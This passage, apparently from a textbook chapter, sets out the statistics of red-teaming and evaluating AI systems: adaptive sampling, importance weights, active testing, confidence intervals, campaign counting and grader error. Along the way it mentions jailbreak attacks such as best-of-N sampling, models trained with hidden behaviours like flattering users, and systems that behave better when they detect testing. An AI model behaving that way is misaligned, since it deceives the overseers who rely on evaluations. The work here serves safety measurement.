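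Even so, if the average conditional error rate in an adaptive search is above 5%, at least one test must have had more than a 5% chance of failing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test of the claim that a system meets some target accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 5% of its inputs. The auditor picks whichever subgroup looks weakest, draws a case from it, bets that the system will do worse than the target, and repeats. If the auditor's capital reaches 20, the auditor concludes that at least one subgroup falls short. Each case must be drawn at random from the real inputs in the chosen subgroup, so hand-written attacks don't qualify.

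This method was tried on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With the target set at 83%, an automated auditor that retrained its predictions after every annotation learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation built on science questions, an auditor who already knew which subgroup was weak could prove the failure with 15 to 25 cases.

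Passing such an audit means much less. Zhou and colleagues also define a test for when an auditor has failed to find a weakness within a set budget, and they tried auditors of different quality on systems with a planted weakness. Auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often missed it, so the systems passed. The verdict was statistically correct because each system had passed that particular audit. Similarly, forty clean tests support the same 7.2% limit whether the person who ran them was a skilled attacker or never came near the weakness.

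## Sampling adaptively with recorded probabilities

A team can concentrate on weak spots *within* a group and still estimate the fixed group rate. It must draw each prompt at random, with probabilities it chooses, and record the probability of each prompt it draws. It can then reweight the results to correct for the concentration.

Suppose plain questions make up 90% of a group's target distribution, and role-play prompts, which ask the assistant to act as a character, make up the other 10%. The assistant fails on 1% of the plain questions and 20% of the role-play prompts, so the fixed group rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The team suspects that role-play prompts cause more errors, so it runs 100 tests of each kind. On average, it finds 1 error among the plain questions and 20 among the role-play prompts, which gives a raw rate of 21/200 = 10.5%.

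### Importance weights

An importance weight is the target probability of a test divided by the probability with which the team sampled it. Here it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a plain question and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a role-play prompt. The team adds up the weights of the errors instead of counting them, which gives 1 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.8. Dividing this sum by the 200 tests gives an estimated error rate of 2.9%.

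To see why this works in general, let $D_g(x)$ be the target probability of prompt $x$, $\pi_i(x)$ the probability with which the team draws it as test $i$, and $p(x)$ the chance of an error on it. With $Y_i$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a pass, each test contributes

$$Z_i=\frac{D_g(X_i)}{\pi_i(X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

and the estimate is the average of the $Z_i$. Given the past, the expected value of one contribution is

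$$E[Z_i\mid\text{past}]=\sum_x \pi_i(x)\,\frac{D_g(x)}{\pi_i(x)}\,p(x)=\sum_x D_g(x)\,p(x)=p_g.$$

The sampling probability cancels separately in every test, so the team can change $\pi_i$ after each result and the differences $Z_i-p_g$ still add up to a martingale. Confidence sequences therefore work as before, except that they now cover the fixed group rate instead of the average conditional error rate.

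The cancellation fails for any prompt that the team could never have drawn. If the team dropped the plain questions, the estimate would average 2.0%, because their 0.9 points would be missing. The recorded probability must also count every way the prompt could have been drawn. Suppose the team draws half of its prompts from the full list and half from role-play alone. The chance that a draw is a role-play prompt is then 0.5 × 10% + 50% = 55%, so every role-play prompt gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, whichever half it came from. This weighting can't be used for prompts that a tester picks by instinct, because there is no probability to record.

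### The cost of small probabilities

Each $Z_i$ lies between 0 and the largest possible weight $W$, so for a fixed number of tests the Hoeffding half-width becomes

$$W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table shows what happens in the example as the team uses more of its 200 tests on role-play. The variance column compares the variance of the reweighted estimate with that of an estimate from ordinary draws from the target distribution.

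| Share of tests on role-play | Weight of a plain question | Relative variance | Hoeffding half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the target share) | 1 | 1 | 9.6 points |
| 33% | 1.3 | 0.61 | 12.9 points |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.69 | 17.3 points |
| 90% | 9 | 2.9 | 86 points |
| 99% | 90 | 29 | 864 points |

Moderately concentrating the tests on role-play makes the estimate more accurate. The best share for role-play is about a third, based on Hait's formula, which samples each kind of test in proportion to its target share times the square root of its mean squared score. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the mean squared score is the error rate. But with 99% of the tests on role-play, one error on a plain question would raise the estimate by 45 percentage points.

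The Hoeffding half-width, however, grows in every row because it depends only on the largest weight. Exact intervals do better, but they can still be wider under the equal split despite its lower variance. With 100 tests of each kind, the team can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each, split the error allowance between them, and combine the endpoints with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For 1 and 20 errors, this gives an interval of 1.2% to 8.6%. If the team had instead drawn 200 prompts from the target distribution and found 6 errors, the ordinary interval would have been 1.1% to 6.4%. The equal split also gives the red team 21 failures to fix instead of 6.

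A floor on the sampling probabilities limits the weights. If the team draws a fixed share $\beta$ of its tests from the target distribution and chooses the rest however it likes, every prompt's probability is at least $\beta$ times its target probability, so no weight exceeds $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the largest weight is 2. Even if all the other tests go to role-play, the variance in the example is 26% below that of ordinary sampling.

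A floor also protects against bad luck early on. Without one, a kind of prompt that happens to pass its first few tests would get fewer and fewer draws, and the team might never learn that it had misjudged that kind. Capping large weights afterward instead of setting a floor would bring back the bias. In the last row of the table, capping the weights at 10 would lower the expected estimate from 2.9% to 2.1%.

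The floor can fall as the search goes on, but not too quickly. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) compare methods for experiments that gradually stop assigning treatments that look inferior. Earlier large-sample intervals for the value of a fixed treatment rule required the assignment probabilities to fall no faster than about $1/\sqrt t$, which is 1% at the 10,000th draw. Whitehouse and colleagues' new method allows a faster decline, but it estimates a different quantity, the gain from switching to the best rule in some class.

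A team may want one set of tests to serve two target distributions, such as ordinary use and a particular attacker's prompts. Hait proves that the largest weight is then at least one plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If ordinary use is 90% plain questions and 10% role-play, and the attacker's prompts are the reverse, that minimum is 1.8, and an equal split between plain questions and role-play achieves it.

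### Dividing tests among groups

The same trade-off arises between groups when the team wants one overall rate. Suppose groups A, B and C account for 80%, 15% and 5% of use. Let $q_j$ be a group's share of use, $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of a single mark, and $n_j$ its number of tests. The variance of the overall estimate is $\sum_j q_j^2\sigma_j^2/n_j$. One more test in group $j$ lowers this by

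$$\frac{q_j^2\sigma_j^2}{n_j(n_j+1)}.$$

Giving each new test to the group where it reduces the variance most makes the number of tests in group $j$ roughly proportional to $q_j\sigma_j$, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If tests in group $j$ cost $c_j$ each, the rule becomes $q_j\sigma_j/\sqrt{c_j}$. Assuming the observed error rates of 3%, 6% and 10% are the true rates, Neyman's rule gives group C 8% of the tests, compared with 5% under sampling in proportion to use. This lowers the variance by only about 3%.

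The rule uses each group's standard deviation, which depends on the error rate the team is trying to estimate. If a team starts with 20 tests in a language with a true error rate of 3%, there is a 54% chance that all 20 tests pass. If they do, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and a team that followed the rule literally would never test that language again.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) deals with this by drawing a plausible variance for each group at random, given its results so far. The next test goes to the group where it would help most if the drawn values were correct. A group with few tests has a wide range of plausible variances, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another test. Morikawa and colleagues tried the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, which they grouped by a model's confidence. The mean squared error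 was about 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers in each group. Rules that plugged in the estimated variances could do more than ten times worse when they started from very few tests. Morikawa and colleagues prove that their estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which is not a guarantee for a group with 40 tests.

### One pooled interval or many

Neyman's rule is for a single overall estimate. An evaluator who also wants an interval for every group could average the ends of the separate intervals to get an overall one, but with $J$ groups this interval is wider than necessary by the earlier factor of $\sqrt J$. In Hait's derivation, an interval from $n$ tests has half-width $r/\sqrt n$, and $J$ equally weighted groups split $N$ tests equally. One pooled interval has half-width $r/\sqrt N$. Each separate interval rests on $N/J$ tests, so it and the average both have half-width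 $r\sqrt{J/N}$. The average is wider than the pooled interval because it allows for every group's estimate being too high at the same time, whereas independent errors mostly offset each other.

The union bound adds to the penalty. For three groups with Hoeffding half-widths at 95% confidence, it raises the factor from 1.7 to 2.0.

Hait used PromptEval, a public record of how 15 language models answered exam questions in 57 subjects under 100 prompt templates, to measure how many more tests are needed when each subject has its own confidence sequence. The two best models differed by about 10 percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence which one was better took a median of 305 paired tests with a single pooled confidence sequence. Combining 57 separate sequences took about 24,000 to 30,000 tests, or 79 to 100 times as many, depending on how the subjects were weighted, even with the best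 allocation of tests. With Hoeffding half-widths and the union bound, the formula predicts a factor of about 120, so the large increase isn't specific to this dataset.

It does exaggerate the advantage of pooling over *every* method that samples by group. Hait points out that sharper tests exist for a single overall rate. These tests combine the groups' evidence without giving each group its own interval, and the replay didn't include them.

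An evaluator who isn't sure how to weight the groups can also take a middle course by naming several weightings in advance. In a version that looked for an advantage in only one direction, establishing it under a single weighting took a median of 185 to 205 tests. Establishing it under three weightings at once, and under any mixture of them, took 285.

If every group does need its own interval, Neyman's rule is no longer the best way to divide the tests. The overall half-width is now proportional to $\sum_j q_j\sigma_j/\sqrt{n_j}$. Moving a test from one group to another stops helping when $q_j\sigma_j/n_j^{3/2}$ is the same everywhere, so

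$$n_j\propto(q_j\sigma_j)^{2/3}.$$

The power of two-thirds evens out the differences between groups. In the running example, it nearly triples group C's share of the tests compared with sampling in proportion to use:

| Group | Share of use | Neyman's rule | Two-thirds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 73% | 61% |
| B | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 8% | 14% |

For half-widths that ignore the variance, such as Hoeffding's, the rule is to allocate tests in proportion to $q_j^{2/3}$. When the replay weighted subjects by their number of questions, this allocation took a median of 23,985 tests, compared with 32,585 for Neyman's rule and 33,085 for equal numbers. The saving of about a quarter is useful but small compared with the saving from not needing 57 intervals.

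The replay also confirmed the disadvantage of large weights. Sampling subjects with variance-minimising probabilities, instead of in proportion to their target weights, raised the median for the pooled sequence from 305 to 405, even though the largest weight was only about 1.9. In a simulation with four groups that differed more, the same strategy lowered the median from 965 to 765.

### Active testing of language models

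Evaluators of language models use importance weights in a method called active testing. They start with a pool of prompts and want to grade as few answers as possible, often because grading takes an expert. A surrogate, usually a smaller model, predicts which prompts the model under test will answer badly, and the evaluators sample those prompts more often.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator called LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator. It corrects for the fact that the evaluator never draws the same prompt twice. When the evaluator grades $M$ prompts from a pool of $N$, the $m$-th one drawn gets the weight

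$$w_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator drew it, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability that a uniform draw from the remaining prompts would have given it. Uniform sampling therefore gives every prompt a weight of 1. In a large pool, a prompt drawn with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about one half. As $M$ approaches $N$, the weights of the earlier draws go to 1, because an evaluator who has graded the whole pool has nothing left to correct.

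They tested Llama 2 models on four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The surrogate's prompt included a few labelled examples, and it needed no further training. They estimated the model's average loss, a score that penalises confident wrong answers, rather than its error rate. With up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like saving about a third of the labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model ten times larger.

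The method did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided tests of the 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. An unreliable grader could cause the same problem for a red team, because a search for failures also finds answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures.

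For tasks where the model writes out its answer, the evidence on LURE conflicts. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions in medicine and science into true-or-false statements about the model's second-choice answer, and used the model's confidence in these statements to guide sampling. Compared with random sampling, their best scoring rule reduced the estimation error by about 40%, but sampling in proportion to the model's raw uncertainty, measured by entropy, nearly doubled it.

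The best rule tested by Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues gives its lowest score to a 50–50 prediction and higher scores to more confident ones. This contradicts their explanation that the rule succeeds by playing down deceptively confident answers. It more likely succeeds because it keeps any prediction's sampling probability from being far smaller than the others. A prediction made with 99.9% confidence gets about 5 times the score of an even one. Under raw entropy, the same confident prediction gets about 1/88 of the score of an even one, so if it is sampled and turns out to be wrong, that single error carries a huge weight.

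*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem. Two versions of LURE failed to beat uniform sampling on any of its four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the importance weights, which magnify the effect of every case where the surrogate is confident and the tested model is not. Their method does not weight each question separately. Instead, the surrogate answers every question ten times, and the questions are sorted into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The method then divides the labels among the groups using an approximate form of Neyman's rule and samples uniformly within each group. It adds a constant to each estimated standard deviation so that the easy group still gets more than a handful of tests.

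This method reached the same squared error as uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. Liu and colleagues used only questions with answers that a program could check, so their results don't cover the kind of open-ended answers that red teams usually grade.

### Active testing with a guaranteed interval

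The active-testing methods above lower the typical error of an estimate but give no guaranteed interval around it. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that does. After each label it calculates

$$\hat S_t=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{graded}}Y_j+\sum_{\text{ungraded}}\hat Y_j\right)+\frac{Y_t-\hat Y_t}{N\,q_t},$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the surrogate's prediction for prompt $j$, $q_t$ is the probability of the prompt just drawn, and the two sums describe the pool just before that draw. The first part fills in the ungraded prompts with predictions. The second uses the newest label to correct them, and its expected value is exactly the total error of the remaining predictions, divided by $N$. Bad predictions therefore make the interval wider but don't bias it. The method bets on these values to form a confidence sequence, and every remaining prompt keeps at least 40% of its uniform probability.

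So far the target has been the error rate on the pool. If the pool is a random sample from a wider distribution, the error rate on that distribution could differ, so the method adds Hoeffding's half-width for $N$ independent tests to each side of the interval. This step uses part of the error allowance. If that part is 2.5%, the added width on each side is 0.6 percentage points for a pool of 68,221 film reviews, 2.1 points for a pool of 5,000 prompts, and 14.8 points for a pool of 100 prompts, even if the team tests every prompt. The term isn't needed when the fixed group rate is defined on the pool itself.

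On three benchmarks, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling to get an interval 5 points wide. Most of that saving remained in a version that sampled uniformly and used no predictions, which needed 37% to 46% fewer labels than the baseline. Guided sampling by itself cut the variance of $\hat S_t$ by 27%, 20% and 5% on the three benchmarks. The method reduces grading but not computation, because the evaluator has to run the tested model on the whole pool beforehand.

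*CELEUS* also reports that leaving out the weights biased the estimate by 1 to 2 percentage points. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the pool into parts during testing and uses the same results to choose the parts and to calculate the interval. In the paper's simulation, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

Guided sampling did less well in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026), which builds confidence sequences for a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and uses earlier models' records to predict which questions the new model will get right. In simulations, uniform sampling was competitive with the more elaborate rules and sometimes beat them, even when the guided rule was given the model's true chance of success on every question. With betting intervals, that rule took much longer than uniform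 sampling to reach the required precision.

Hsu and Shekhar again attribute this to the smallest sampling probability. If a single draw could carry a huge weight, the bettor has to keep every stake small to avoid losing more than the available capital, so the capital grows slowly. They add that in 2026 Sfyraki and Wang reached a similar conclusion about uniform sampling for a related problem, where prompts arrive in a fixed order and the evaluator decides which to label. The possible gain from adaptive sampling is also limited. If all questions are about equally hard, uniform sampling is close to the best choice. In the role-play example, where one kind of prompt failed 20 times as often as the other, the best possible split lowered the variance by only 39%.

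The reported savings use different measures of success and different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. The methods also differ in what they let an evaluator claim:

| Work | Result | Uncertainty reported | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | 32% lower squared error | Rough estimate, no guarantee | Wider distribution |
| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | About 40% lower squared error | None | Finite pool |
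| Liu and colleagues | 15–28% fewer labels | None | Finite pool |
| Morikawa and colleagues | 7–14% lower squared error | Large-sample approximation | Finite pool in the tests, wider distribution in the theory |
| *CELEUS* | 54–62% fewer labels | Confidence sequence | Finite pool, or wider distribution with an extra term |
| Hsu and Shekhar | No consistent gain | Confidence sequence | Finite set of questions |

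For a small group, the choice of method depends on whether the evaluator needs a guarantee. If guided sampling saved 22.9% of the tests, 40 guided tests in group C would be about as accurate as 52 random ones. But the guided tests would carry unequal weights, so the evaluator could no longer apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the total count, as they could with 40 random tests.

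## When the search has no recorded probabilities

Importance weights don't work for prompts that a human expert picks on a hunch. An automated attacker that writes its own prompts has a probability for each one in principle, but nobody can list all the wordings it might have produced and say how likely each one is in the target distribution. In both cases, the team can treat the whole search as one trial and repeat it, or estimate the group's error rate from a separate random sample.

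### Counting whole campaigns

A campaign is one complete run of a search, from a fresh start to its stopping rule. Suppose a team runs 30 campaigns in language C, each with 100 probes (inputs tried during the search), and none of them gets a forbidden answer. Whatever happens inside a campaign, it either succeeds or fails. If the 30 campaigns are independent runs of the same procedure, the exact upper limit for a clean record applies with $n=30$:

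$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%.$$

So with 95% confidence, a campaign of this kind has less than a 9.5% chance of succeeding. If the team counted the 3,000 probes as independent tests, the same formula would give a limit of 0.1% on the chance of an error on a single probe. The two limits are compatible, since a 0.1% chance on each of 100 probes adds up to nearly 10% over a campaign, but it would be wrong to quote 0.1% as the chance that a determined attacker gets through.

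In the running example, counting campaigns leaves very little data for the smaller groups. The table assumes that every campaign had 20 probes and continued after a success. The error counts don't determine how many campaigns succeeded, so the fourth column is also assumed.

| Group | Errors / probes | Campaigns | Successful campaigns | 95% interval for campaign success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 30.3–50.3% |
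| B | 12 / 200 | 10 | 6 | 26.2–87.8% |
| C | 4 / 40 | 2 | 1 | 1.3–98.7% |

For Kaur, a fresh start means a different operator or random seed, with nothing shared between runs. Sharing notes from an earlier campaign or a file of successful prompts would link the runs. If ten people run three campaigns each, one person's campaigns probably resemble each other, so the team has only ten independent units. If all 30 campaigns fail, the chance that a person from the same pool succeeds at least once in three campaigns has an upper limit of 25.9%.

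A campaign success rate also applies only to one stated procedure, including its instructions and time limit. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the instructions of an automated exercise changed both the attacks it generated and the harms it found. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found techniques for overriding the safeguards in every system it tested, so success with unlimited time wouldn't distinguish one system from another. But for biological misuse, the time needed to succeed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

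A program can run the same procedure many times from an identical start. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this with C3LLM, the method in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* They define a probability distribution over whole conversations, draw 50 conversations independently and have a language model grade the answers. They calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a conversation contains a harmful answer. In one of their distributions, each question depends on whether the model refused the previous one. The 50 conversations are still independent, because the rule for adapting stays the same and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

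Under this adaptive distribution, the median intervals for each model in each of two harm categories ranged from 0–7.1% to 56.5–83.0%. The 68 scenarios, four distributions and six models give 1,632 intervals, each at the 95% level, so about 80 could miss the true rate. The intervals describe only the conversations this program generates, and a human attacker might succeed more or less often.

### When a failed search is evidence of safety

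A low campaign success rate is reassuring only if the same campaign would succeed more often against an unsafe system. Kaur turns this into a calculation. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

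Kaur's examples use made-up rates to show how much the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$ matters:

| Procedure | Failed trials | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| Campaign that separates the two well | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |

Kaur reports the last two results as 3.17 and 2.92 bits, the base-2 logarithms of 9 and 7.6. One failed campaign of the better kind is therefore stronger evidence than five failed campaigns of the other kind, although both kinds succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as that one campaign.

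The required drop in the odds that the system is unsafe depends on where they start and how bad each mistake would be. If the odds start even, and releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, they have to fall to 1:100. Three failed campaigns of the better kind are enough, whereas the fixed list would require 9,204 clean prompts.

To measure $q_1$, the team needs a positive control, a model known to be unsafe on which it can run the same campaign. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and ran an automated investigator 16 times on each. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with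 the best additional tool. Even if it never reported such a behaviour in a sound model, one failed run would divide the odds that a model has the behaviour by only 1.6 with chat access or 2.4 with the tool.

An average success rate can also exaggerate the evidence from repeated failures. With chat access alone, the investigator found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. If an unsafe model is equally likely to have either, the average success rate is 60%. At that rate, five failures in a row would have a 1% chance. The actual chance is 11%, because the investigator often misses the harder behaviour in all five runs. Five failures therefore divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 9 instead of 100.

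The control itself needs checking, because a good search will look weak if the control has little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did.

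Running ten campaigns against each reference model also leaves the success rates uncertain. If 9 of 10 succeed against the unsafe model and 1 of 10 against the acceptable one, the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 55.5% to 99.7% and 0.3% to 44.5%. If the true rates are 55.5% and 44.5%, a failed campaign divides the odds that the tested model is unsafe by 1.25, instead of the 9 implied by the observed rates.

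Kaur considers $q_0$ the harder rate to estimate and suggests using an upper limit for it, which may understate the strength of the evidence. If the target system can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a $q_1$ measured on the control is too high, and the formula overstates the evidence from a failed search. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive searches can find very rare harms with far fewer trials than random testing.

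Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each harm category. The fields include the unit of trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results in that unit, the number of answers per prompt, and a bound that allows for clustering. Other fields record $q_1$ and $q_0$, the control behind them, the resulting change in the odds, and the costs and starting odds that set the threshold.

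### A random sample kept apart from the search

Repeated campaigns are expensive, and they don't estimate the fixed group rate. To estimate that rate, the team can draw a fresh random sample from each group's list. It chooses the sample size in advance, runs every prompt in its own session and counts every result. The people or programs doing the search must not influence the sample, for example by replacing a prompt with one they know causes a failure. The tests in the sample are then independent, and the exact binomial interval applies however adaptive the search was.

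Suppose group C's 40 tests came from a search that found 4 errors, and the team then tests 200 random prompts in the same language and finds one error. The search's 10% error rate estimates the average conditional error rate of that search. The random sample puts the group's fixed error rate between 0.01% and 2.8%. Combining the two gives 5 errors in 240 tests, or 2.1%, which doesn't estimate a useful quantity.

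| Data | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One search | Specific failures to fix, and the average conditional error rate of that search | How often another search would succeed |
| Repeated campaigns | The chance that a campaign of the same kind succeeds | The fixed group rate |
| Fresh random sample | The fixed group rate | Whether a skilled attacker would find a failure |

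The search can sometimes raise the lower limit. If the list has 5,000 equally likely prompts, the search's four errors came from four different prompts on it, and the assistant always answers a given prompt the same way, then the error rate on the list is at least 4/5,000, or 0.08%. The lower limit from the random sample is only 0.01%.

The sample can't replace the search, however. If one prompt in 10,000 fails, 200 random prompts have only a 2% chance of including a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, similarly recommends open-ended red teaming for discovering new kinds of failure but describes it as insufficient for standardised measurement.

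### How a search collects the grader's mistakes

A random sample doesn't correct the grader. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and the grader detects 90% of errors but also flags 3% of acceptable answers. The expected observed rate is

$$0.90\times1\%+0.03\times99\%=3.87\%,$$

and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are actually acceptable. Real graders can be worse. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting audio-language models, people checked a grader's marks on 500 answers. The grader had flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe answers, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones. With those rates, a true error rate of 1% would appear as 14.5%.

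A search makes this problem worse. If the assistant never errs and the grader flags 3% of its answers at random, a campaign that stops at the first flag within 100 answers will report finding an error 95% of the time. A search that follows the grader's flags can also move away from true errors. For example, if one kind of prompt produces true errors 1% of the time and is flagged 3.87% of the time, while another never produces a true error but is flagged 20% of the time, the search will move its tests to the second kind, where every flag is a false alarm.

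*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this with 6,642 human labels on answers from automated attacks against four models. One attack, best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 variations of a request and looks for an answer the grader flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

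Another attack uses a grader's scores as its reward. When a grader called JailJudge scored the answers this attack drew from one model, it gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It did so 64% of the time for the version of the attack without this reward.

The paper concludes that graders do little better than a coin flip on red-team answers, but people labelled only answers that a first grader had already flagged. The result therefore measures how well other graders judge flagged answers, not how accurate they are on all answers. The flagged answers still determine a reported success rate.

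The simplest remedy for campaigns is to have people check every reported success, since there are usually few. Asking a second model is less reliable because graders tend to make the same mistakes. In the study, three of the graders were right at most 30% of the time on answers that every other grader had misjudged.

### Correcting each group's rate with human labels

On the random sample, human labels can correct the rate itself. Let $r$ be the share of answers the grader flags, $d$ its detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Solving the equation for the observed rate gives

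$$\hat p=\frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

With the numbers above, this is $(3.87-3)/(90-3)=1\%$. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in $d$ and $f$. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance is

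$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here the grader marks $n$ answers, and people separately label $m_0$ acceptable answers and $m_1$ errors. Suppose the grader marks 2,000 random answers from a group, and people label another 200, of which 198 are acceptable and 2 are errors. The next table compares the approximate 95% half-widths:

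| Method | Centre | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks, uncorrected | 3.87% | 0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1% | 2.9 points |
| Grader's average plus the average human correction | 1% | 2.5 points |
| The same, with the grader's marks weighted optimally | 1% | 1.2 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 1% | 1.4 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen interval is more than three times as wide, mostly because 198 acceptable answers are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. It is also twice as wide as the interval from the human labels alone, so using the grader's 2,000 marks makes the estimate less precise here.

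The third row uses prediction-powered inference, which Stanford AIMS Lab recommends. It takes the grader's average over the large sample and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's marks on the labelled sample. The fourth row uses a refinement that gives the grader's marks a weight of about 0.2 in this example, so it does slightly better than human labels alone.

All five half-widths are large-sample approximations, and they are rough when the labels include only two errors. An evaluator who wants a guarantee can apply Clopper–Pearson to the human labels, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 3.6% for 2 errors in 200. For a group of 40 tests, people can grade every answer.

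If the team does rely on a correction, it needs separate labels for each group. Suppose languages A and C both have a true error rate of 1%, but the grader's false-alarm rate is 3% in A and 8% in C. The observed rates are 3.87% and 8.82%. Applying A's correction to C gives 6.7%, so the assistant appears to do much worse in C even though only the grading differs.

Lee and colleagues regard reusable labels as a strength of the Rogan–Gladen method because it remains valid when the labelled and tested answers come from different distributions. This requires the grader's two error rates to stay the same, which is doubtful across languages. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar assumption by using one set of labels to compare two models. On one subject, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. The correction divides by $d-f$,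 so the error grows as $d-f$ shrinks. For one grader on biology questions, $d-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

### From the sample to real use

Even with perfect grading, the random sample bounds the error rate only on the list it came from. Suppose the assistant fails on every prompt in one dialect of language C, which makes up 0.1% of the list but 90% of what real users write. A sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no errors, in which case the evaluator would correctly report that the fixed group rate is below 1.5%, even though the deployment rate is at least 90%. Kaur argues more generally that a sample with no errors puts no upper limit on the deployment rate without an assumption linking the distribution of prompts on the list to the distribution in deployment.

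One such assumption is that no input is more than $W$ times as likely in real use as on the list. Writing $P(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in use, $D_g(x)$ for its probability on the list and $p(x)$ for its chance of an error,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\le W\sum_x D_g(x)\,p(x).$$

The deployment rate is therefore at most $W$ times the fixed group rate. With $W=5$, a limit of 1.5% on the list becomes about 7.4% in deployment. In the dialect example $W$ is 900, and the limit is useless. We can't tell from the test results which value of $W$ is right, because that depends on what people send.

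Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that a cleverer estimator can't avoid the problem. Suppose the inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and $\delta$ in use, and an unsafe model always fails on them while a safe one never does. For any method of estimating the deployment rate from $m$ independent tests, the expected error in the worst case is at least

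$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If triggers make up one test input in 10,000 but half of real inputs, this is about 12 percentage points after 200 tests. The proof compares a safe and an unsafe model that behave identically except on the triggers. No trigger appears in 98% of samples, and the evaluator then cannot tell which model it is testing.

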